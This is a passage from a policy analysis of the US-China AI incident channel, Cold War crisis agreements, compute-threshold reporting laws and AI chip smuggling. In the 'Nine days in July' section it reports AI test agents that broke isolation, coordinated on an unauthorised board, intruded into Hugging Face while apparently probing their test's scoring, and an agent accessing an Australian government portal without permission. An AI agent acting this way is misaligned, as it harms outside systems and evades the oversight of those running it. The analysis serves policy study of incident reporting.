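Bessent previewed the next round of talks in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The channel was still a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) described it as a way to give rapid warning of serious incidents.

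Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control. Bessent made a more specific claim the next day in a television interview, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He worded it two ways, saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

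The first of those versions would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. Whether a cyber intrusion counts as major might depend on who was hit. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. For now, the pledge rests on one American official's account of a conversation, which is weaker evidence than the parallel summaries of 2024 and September 2026.

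At the same summit, Trump rejected international control of AI. Interfax-Ukraine, citing Fox News, reported that he told APEC leaders he opposed any "globalist" regulation that might restrain the technology, though he granted that its few bad elements needed careful handling. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's. In Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. These positions are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies rather than to limits as such. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had drawn the same distinction in September, when he welcomed dialogue but warned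 against letting it "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry, by contrast, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and advocated a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

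As of 5 December, neither government had announced whether the channel was running, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. The next opportunity is probably the G20 summit in Miami later in December, where observers expect Trump and Xi to meet again, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

### What the Cold War agreements settled first

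During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The United States and the Soviet Union responded with the hotline memorandum of June 1963, which provided for teleprinters rather than telephones. Its annex specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio route through Tangier, the equipment and the encryption. Each side agreed to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government.

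The memorandum didn't specify what the messages should be about, which made sense because the two leaders using the line could judge for themselves what was urgent. In June 1967, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the USS *Liberty*, a US Navy ship that Israeli forces had just attacked. Soviet radar operators could see the planes but couldn't tell what their purpose was.

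The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was for people much further down the chain of command. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and sometimes colliding with each other. The two navies accepted no limits on their size, but they agreed on rules that a captain could apply without asking superiors for instructions. Captains were not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and were to use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby. The navies would, as a rule, give three to five days' notice of actions that endangered shipping, exchange information about collisions through their naval attachés, and meet every year to review what had gone wrong.

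A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war is closer to what the AI channel would need. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless.

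The published terms of the AI channel are much less specific. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

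The original American proposal covered AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. That standard spares officials many trivial reports, but someone has to judge the threat before sending a warning, which is hardest in the first hours of an intrusion. A trigger that requires less judgment would be any AI agent operating without permission on computers in the other country. It would produce more messages, most of them routine, but officials could handle those by ordinary correspondence and reserve the urgent line for attacks still in progress and incidents involving hospitals, power grids or military networks.

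A channel also needs someone obliged to answer. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, who declined. The equipment was in place, but Washington had no understanding with Beijing that China would answer in a crisis even when it was angry.

### Nine days in July

An intrusion in July 2026 shows how hard it would be to send a useful warning. Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that the attackers were probably a swarm of its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability. It then moved to contain them.

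METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. It also found that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American infrastructure on 13 July, and it could reasonably have suspected an intelligence agency. Washington could not have corrected the mistake, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own test. A US official answering a call from Beijing on 14 July could honestly have said only that the government had not ordered an attack and was looking into it, which is also what an official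 covering up a real attack would have said.

OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began, and that delay is a larger obstacle than the time it takes to place a call. A government can't pass on a warning until the company notices the problem and reports it. An international channel therefore needs a domestic one that requires developers to tell their government about an escaped agent within hours, with monitoring good enough to make that possible. The channel should also allow early messages to be incomplete. "One of our companies may be responsible, and we will call again in six hours" would have been useful to a Chinese duty officer on 14 July, even if it later proved wrong.

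The Australian case did cross a border. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In late September, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) listed the intrusion among the incidents that had prompted concern. Australia and the United States are close allies that share intelligence, so their governments had other ways to talk and little reason to suspect each other.

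Neither would be true of China. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

### Telling an accident from an attack

To hold a state responsible for an AI agent's intrusion, investigators have to connect the intrusion to a particular model, the model to its operator, and the operator to a government. A developer's records can help with the first two steps. If the model has open weights, though, investigators still won't know who ran it, even if they are confident which model was used.

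The choice of target gives some indication of motive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently after information about their own test, which would be an odd priority for a spy agency. But foreign intelligence services do want health insurance records, so an accidental break-in at a Chinese equivalent of the Medicare portal would look just like espionage from the outside.

The developer holds the best evidence: the instructions given to the agents, the logs of what they did, and a record of when staff intervened. An example with invented numbers shows how much this evidence could matter. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that an intrusion was a deliberate attack, and the other side then sends a message calling it an accident. If the other side would send that message after 95% of accidents and, because lying is easy, after 80% of attacks, the government's estimate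 should drop only to about 17%. If the message comes with logs that an attacker could convincingly fake one time in ten, the estimate should drop below 3%.

Promising to provide evidence can also backfire. If companies find their logs in time after only half of all accidents, a missing log raises the estimated probability of an attack from 20% to about 31%, even though accidents often go unexplained for innocent reasons. After the Hugging Face incident, the logs would have come too late for any deadline shorter than a week.

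Governments would hesitate to share logs of a successful intrusion, because the logs show how to repeat it and may reveal what an unreleased model can do. The two sides could agree to share a minimum, such as the time the agents started, the addresses they used, the systems they entered and the time the developer shut them down. These facts are hard to invent because the victim can check them against its own records, and they reveal relatively little.

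International law offers only partial help. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a private company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. An AI agent's escape from a commercial test meets none of these conditions. But a government can also be at fault for staying silent about a danger. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mine damage to British warships in its waters because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them.

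States disagree about how far that duty extends to computer networks. If it does apply, a government that learns of an escaped agent takes on some responsibility for warning those at risk, which is a good reason to have a channel. The duty also gives officials a perverse incentive not to ask their companies too many questions, but a domestic reporting requirement would make it harder for them to stay uninformed.

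In a case reported on 5 December, hackers with links to China used an AI tool called Artex to target sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Hackeri asociați cu China ar fi folosit inteligența artificială* (Dumitrescu, 2026). The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation and said that China opposes hacking. Beijing has given similar answers for years, so American officials will learn almost nothing from this one, whether or not it is true. If a Chinese developer loses control of an AI agent and Beijing truthfully reports it, those officials may discount the report for the same reason.

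### Why an alert is not a threat

A deterrence norm would add consequences. For example, it might state that if AI agents in one country are attacking the other's power grid, and the first government does not stop them within a day of being told, the second will treat the attack as deliberate and respond in kind. Neither government's September list contains such a rule, and Bessent did not describe any penalty for breaking the pledge on military decisions. That pledge would also be hard to monitor, because an outsider watching a missile launch cannot tell whether a person approved it.

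An alert channel can still support deterrence, including a regime of threatened sabotage such as MAIM, by reducing mistakes. In the version of Myerson's formula that allows for errors, *c*(*d* − *f*), a resolute state with poor intelligence scored only 0.18. If honest warnings cut its false-alarm rate, *f*, from 0.3 to 0.1, the score doubles to 0.36 without any new threat. But attackers can also send false warnings to excuse their attacks. If these also lower the state's detection rate, *d*, from 0.5 to 0.3, the score falls back to 0.18. The outcome depends on the evidence sent with the warnings.

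The two governments need to decide whether a warning obliges the receiver to show restraint. A sender may keep quiet about an accident for fear that admitting it would invite retaliation or a demand for compensation. The receiver may fear that accepting the explanation means giving up the right to respond. In one workable bargain, the sender would shut down the agents and help repair the damage, while the receiver would hold off on retaliation for a short fixed period and keep its other claims. This goes a little beyond the 1971 US-Soviet agreement, which put the duty to act on the weapon's owner.

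### Whether talks without obligations are worth having

Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Officials who have met several times know whom to call and can recognise when the other side is behaving unusually. The yearly reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement are good evidence for this, since they continued through some of the worst periods of the Cold War. The AI talks have also survived some friction. The leaders discussed AI at the Shenzhen meeting even though Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips three days earlier. Fudan University (2026), in a commentary on the May summit, called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising.

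Sceptics can point out that none of this is binding. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. They could also define "incident" differently, and might discover this only when one government failed to use the channel for something the other considered an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

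The sceptics are right that the present texts carry no penalties, but this matters less for a warning channel than it would for a moratorium. A state that secretly breaks a moratorium may gain a decisive lead, whereas one that fails to report an accident gains little and risks having the accident mistaken for an attack. Each state therefore has a selfish reason to report accidents even if nothing compels it to. The Incidents at Sea Agreement had no penalties either, and it worked largely because neither navy wanted to lose ships in a collision.

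That incentive is weaker when the incident is embarrassing or when nobody has traced it yet, and it may not be equally strong on both sides. Most of the publicly known escapes so far involve American companies, so the United States might send most of the notices and wonder what China was leaving out. The two governments could rehearse by each sending the other a report of an invented incident at an inconvenient hour and timing the reply. This would quickly show whether anyone was answering, without requiring a treaty or revealing secrets.

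## Laws that make developers declare large training runs

The US government can tell China only what American companies tell it, and as of early December 2026 no federal statute requires an AI developer to report an escaped agent or a large training run. California and the European Union have reporting laws, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and a national bill is pending in Congress. Under all four, who must report depends partly on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

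### Counting the operations

A developer can work out its training compute from its plans. For most language models, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust that weight takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only those weights count in the calculation.

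Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A training run of about 9.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but 4% short of the 10²⁶ that American rules use. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would take it over the American threshold.

An outsider who doesn't know the model's size can count from the hardware instead. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, doing useful work at 40% of that speed, performs:

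10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day

At that rate, 100,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about 29. Assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, the longer run costs about $140 million.

The hardware count gives a rough estimate because it depends on how fast the chips ran. At 30% of top speed, the same 29 days would yield only 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the American threshold. A regulator who knows the number of chips and the dates can tell a 10²⁶ run from a 10²⁴ run, but needs the developer's own records to determine whether a run near the threshold crossed it.

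### Five sets of rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the American threshold in October 2023, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act adopted the same number. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) also used it in the FRONTIER Act, a bill they introduced in July 2026. The last row is based on the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and its sponsors' explanation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

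| Rule | Threshold | What developers tell the government, and when | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | To the Commerce Department, on an ongoing basis: current and planned training, security, who holds the weights, safety-test results, large computing clusters | Nothing | None in the order itself; the Defense Production Act, on which it relied, punishes wilful refusal with up to $10,000 and a year in prison |
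| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | To the European Commission: notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it; serious incidents without undue delay | A list of the models concerned; a summary of each model's training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10²⁶; most duties also need yearly revenue above $500 million | To the state's Office of Emergency Services: critical incidents within 15 days; a summary of risks from internal use every three months | A safety framework; a report with each new model | $1 million per violation |
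| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶; main duties also need yearly revenue above $500 million | To an office in the Department of Financial Services: critical incidents within 72 hours; a statement of ownership | A safety framework; a report with each new model | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill of July 2026) | 10²⁶; further duties depend on spending and revenue | To the Commerce Department: critical incidents within 72 hours; a summary of risks from internal use every three months; a yearly statement of ownership | A safety framework; an audit report with redactions; a report with each new model; a list of registered companies | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

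The revoked order came closest of these to making companies declare each run. It required them to report planned and ongoing training to the Commerce Department. The order also covered any computing cluster in a single data centre, linked by fast networks, with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. That equals 100,000 of the chips in the example above, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations within about a month, so officials who knew where these clusters were would also have known who could train at that scale. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

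The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models because of a worry that small biological design tools could be dangerous. A hundred chips would reach that threshold in the same 29 days.

The EU rule also requires companies to give notice of particular models. The rationale is that a company must book computing time well ahead and so knows in advance that it will cross the compute threshold. A model that crosses it is only presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning that it could do large-scale harm across the EU. The company can argue otherwise, and the Commission can also put models that fall below the threshold in this category. A company with such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds and protect the weights. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine companies for breaching them since August 2026. But the Act mainly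 governs models on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratories may never appear on the Commission's list.

In the United States, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations to produce documents about how they manage catastrophic risk, but neither requires advance notice of a run. The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model until it had filed a statement with the Commerce Department. The statement lists the company's names, offices, owners and contact people, so a company with a current statement could begin a run ten times larger than any previous one without telling the department.

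Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI policy, wants members of Congress to have OpenAI, Anthropic and Google testify under oath about which models they are training and with how much compute. Under Executive Order 14110, the government would have received much of that information without a hearing.

The FRONTIER Act would require more incident reporting than California's SB 53 does. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that part of SB 53 would not have required a report. The federal bill has no such condition. If the model was above the bill's threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had lost control. The nine days before OpenAI discovered the attack would not have counted towards the 72 hours,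 so the deadline would have been about 23 July.

### Why legislators chose compute

A major advantage of compute over test results and user numbers is that the developer knows it before training starts. Testing requires a model, and users can be counted only after release. Two engineers who disagree about whether a model is dangerous should also calculate roughly the same number of operations.

Another advantage of a high threshold is that it exempts almost all developers. Few organisations can spend $140 million on a single run, and legislators have narrowed the group further with revenue minimums. A discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 applied its main duties to developers with yearly revenue of at least $500 million. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, says this would capture firms including OpenAI, Anthropic,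 Google, Meta and xAI. The July bill has three tiers, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

### When a smaller run makes a better model

A compute threshold works best if more training compute reliably produces a more capable model. This was roughly true while developers improved their models mainly through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It has become less true since about 2024.

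The clearest counterexample is OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a generally less capable model released six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have taken a smaller pretrained model and put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch expected the dip in compute to be temporary, because reinforcement learning would itself soon need enormous amounts of compute. The comparison remains an estimate because OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

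Even a temporary dip in training compute can create a gap in the law. The FRONTIER Act requires the safety framework to cover each "frontier model", but limits the term to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a company's older model is above that threshold and its better new model is below it, the framework doesn't have to cover the new one.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, so the 9.6 × 10²⁵ model in the example would cross the threshold with about 4% more training. The statutes are less clear about what to count in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many attempts and the developer may discard most of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six. If a developer keeps one token in ten, each kept token uses 6 operations per weight for learning alone,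 or 26 when generation is included. A company near the threshold could therefore change its declared reinforcement learning compute more than fourfold by choosing whether to count generation.

DeepSeek's models show that a strong model can fall well below the compute thresholds. DeepSeek reports that V3, the model on which it built R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. R1 needed some additional reinforcement learning, but probably not enough to reach either threshold.

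Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, makes compute even harder to count. The second model can acquire some of the first's abilities with a much smaller run, because most of the learning was done in training the first. Under the EU Act's preamble, compute spent generating artificial training data counts towards the total, but a company that buys or copies a rival's outputs may not know how much compute went into them. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new one cost more than $5 million.

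No threshold counts the compute a model uses when it runs, although modern models often do better on hard problems if they can reason for longer. Counting it would not help much, because a very small amount could determine whether a model finds a flaw in a piece of software. A 400-billion-parameter model performs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a thousand attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, take about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single chip could do that in two or three days, and it is less than a millionth of the compute used to train the model.

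As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold also misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take only about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. The FRONTIER Act tells a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to consider such advances when reviewing the threshold every two years. But the Under Secretary may only raise the threshold, and more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

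Training compute is still a decent way to identify the most important AI companies, since those with the strongest models also tend to do the largest runs. OpenAI, for example, would probably have met the threshold through GPT-4.5 even if GPT-5 did not. But compute is a poor way to decide which of a company's models deserves the closest attention, or to find a newcomer that has learned to get more capability from less compute.

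### Spending, capabilities and automated research

One fix is to consider a company's finances as well as its models. A test of revenue alone would miss a rich laboratory with no revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before selling anything. The June draft would have placed no obligations on such a laboratory, even if it trained frontier models.

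The July bill partly closes this gap. It requires any developer above 10²⁶ to report critical incidents and to publish a report when it deploys a model. The safety framework, yearly audit, registration and quarterly reports on internal use apply only to a "large" developer, defined as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months and taken in more than $50 million. A laboratory that spends $3 billion, sells nothing and doesn't release its models would only have to report incidents. In November, Trahan published a revised outline with a simpler test for the most demanding duties. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that developers that had spent $5 billion over 36 months would face continuing independent assessments by on-site assessors, who could examine internal models and question staff.

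Staying below a spending threshold is harder than staying below a compute threshold for a single run, because spending includes failed experiments and reinforcement learning. A spending threshold would still miss a company that distils a rival's model cheaply.

Another fix is to test models for dangerous capabilities. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, along with information about their training. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check for serious cyber capabilities or the ability to help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Testing would give the government much more information than an operation count,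 but only after the model exists and could be stolen.

Reports on internal use are meant to close that gap. A company may use its best model for months before selling it, above all to speed up its own research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) argues that automated research could accelerate progress with little warning, and that most of the evidence about it stays inside the companies. It cites the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, which would require reports on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Read literally, that wording is too narrow because it leaves out research that staff prompt a model to do, as they normally would.

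Trahan's revised bill would address the subject more directly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, which is close to the intelligence recursion that worries Hendrycks and his colleagues. Part of the industry seems willing to accept some official measurement. A frontier developer's June blueprint would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measure recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

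These triggers work better together than as alternatives. A short notice of each large run costs a developer little and could apply at a low threshold, perhaps the EU's. Audits and on-site assessors cost much more, so it makes sense to reserve them for companies whose spending or test results suggest they are close to something dangerous. The FRONTIER Act includes most of this second tier but does not require a notice of each large run.

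### Trade secrets and small developers

Companies have reason to worry about what their reports reveal. A competitor can use the size of a planned run to estimate when a new model will arrive and how ambitious it is, and the reports could attract spies, a concern that Sastry and colleagues raise.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may redact trade secrets and security details from its published reports if it explains why, but it must keep the unredacted text for at least five years and send the Commerce Department a full copy. The department must limit access to incident and risk reports to staff who need them. A developer that, for security reasons, gives a model only to selected partners under confidentiality rules could delay the public report until a wider release. These provisions would not reduce the risk of spying, because the department would still hold the full reports.

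Fist and colleagues think the commercial worry is manageable because leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry-wide technical trends, so publishing those would not change who is ahead. They would still limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave, and would not make companies publish their science or their progress in automating research. A confidential notice that a run of a certain size will start in a certain quarter would reveal far less than most of what they would mandate.

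The FRONTIER Act's burden on small developers depends partly on how it counts training compute. Its sponsors say that it spares smaller companies by tying coverage to large investments (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). This is true of the audit and framework requirements, but the lowest tier has no minimum revenue or spending, and the bill adds the compute of the original training run to the compute a later developer uses to modify the model. On one reading, a university group that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model already above 10²⁶ operations has trained a frontier model. It would then owe a report on release and face the same maximum fine as Google, $1 million a day. Congress could avoid this result by adding a sentence that copies the Commission's guidelines, which generally treat someone who modifies a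 model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act has fed a broader suspicion that AI regulation favors large companies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has warned of "regulatory moats", rules that large companies can afford and that keep smaller ones out. OpenAI's support doesn't prove that the bill is a moat, since the company already publishes much of what the bill requires. The bill would create a moat if licensed assessors charged new companies as much as established ones, but under the July text only the very largest developers would need an assessor.

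Trade groups complain instead about the number of laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which were enacted, and estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the savings estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers AI laws of every kind, so it is almost no guide to the cost of reporting rules for a handful of frontier developers.

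### The FRONTIER Act's prospects

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. Its sponsors aimed that clause at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315. Trahan's outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would stay in force. As of 29 November she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

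The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it lapses when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so supporters would need about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House even if every Democrat voted to override.

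Most declaration requirements in 2027 will therefore probably come from state laws, but these are not secure either. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate has been friendlier to the states, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

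## The Chip Security Act and tracking exported AI chips

Governments can enforce reporting laws only against developers they can fine, which excludes a laboratory in China that trains its models on smuggled American chips. To address such smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way to check where advanced AI chips are after selling them abroad. In early December 2026, congressional negotiators were attaching the bill to the annual US defence package.

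### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled in total. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier examples, that many chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a week, but only if one owner gathered them in one place. Smuggled chips probably end up spread among many buyers.

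Estimates of this kind come from statistical models. Indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have tried to estimate how much smuggling went undetected. Feldgoise notes that it matters a great deal whether the undetected share is 50% or 90%. If the known schemes involved 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 at 50% and 500,000 at 90%.

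Published estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) puts the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, puts it at about 140,000, equal to roughly 10% of China's AI training capacity, or as much as 40% on the highest estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that Epoch AI has suggested smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute, and possibly most of it.

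Paper records show far fewer chips. In September, C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, published findings from Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, mostly as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The universities paid about $30,000 a chip, and at that price the shipments would have held about 440 chips. The documented total is therefore about 500, roughly a thousandth of the estimated 450,000. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips named in the documents.

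The largest sum in the C4ADS report is the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported between 2022 and 2025. That figure measures imports, not smuggling, but C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) relays a Reuters report that a former Megaspeed executive arranged at least $7.5 billion in shipments to Chinese companies, an allegation that investigators are still examining.

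In New York, a broker pleaded guilty in a case over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). That sum includes parts other than the AI chips, so assuming a price of $30,000 per chip, the servers held at most about 83,000 chips. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested another man, whom they accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with papers that gave Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations.

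Nvidia calls the smuggling "a drop in the bucket". Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*), but those cases cover only smugglers who were caught. The company also says that tens of millions of its processors are in service in approved countries. If the number is 30 million, 450,000 smuggled chips would equal only 1.5% of it but could still be a large part of what China has.

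### What the bill requires

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the latest public version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a writer who says she has no legal background, quotes the bill's main provisions. Any covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism" for verifying whether the chip has gone somewhere forbidden. The mechanism may be software, firmware (the low-level code built into a device), hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the customer's approved site would also qualify.

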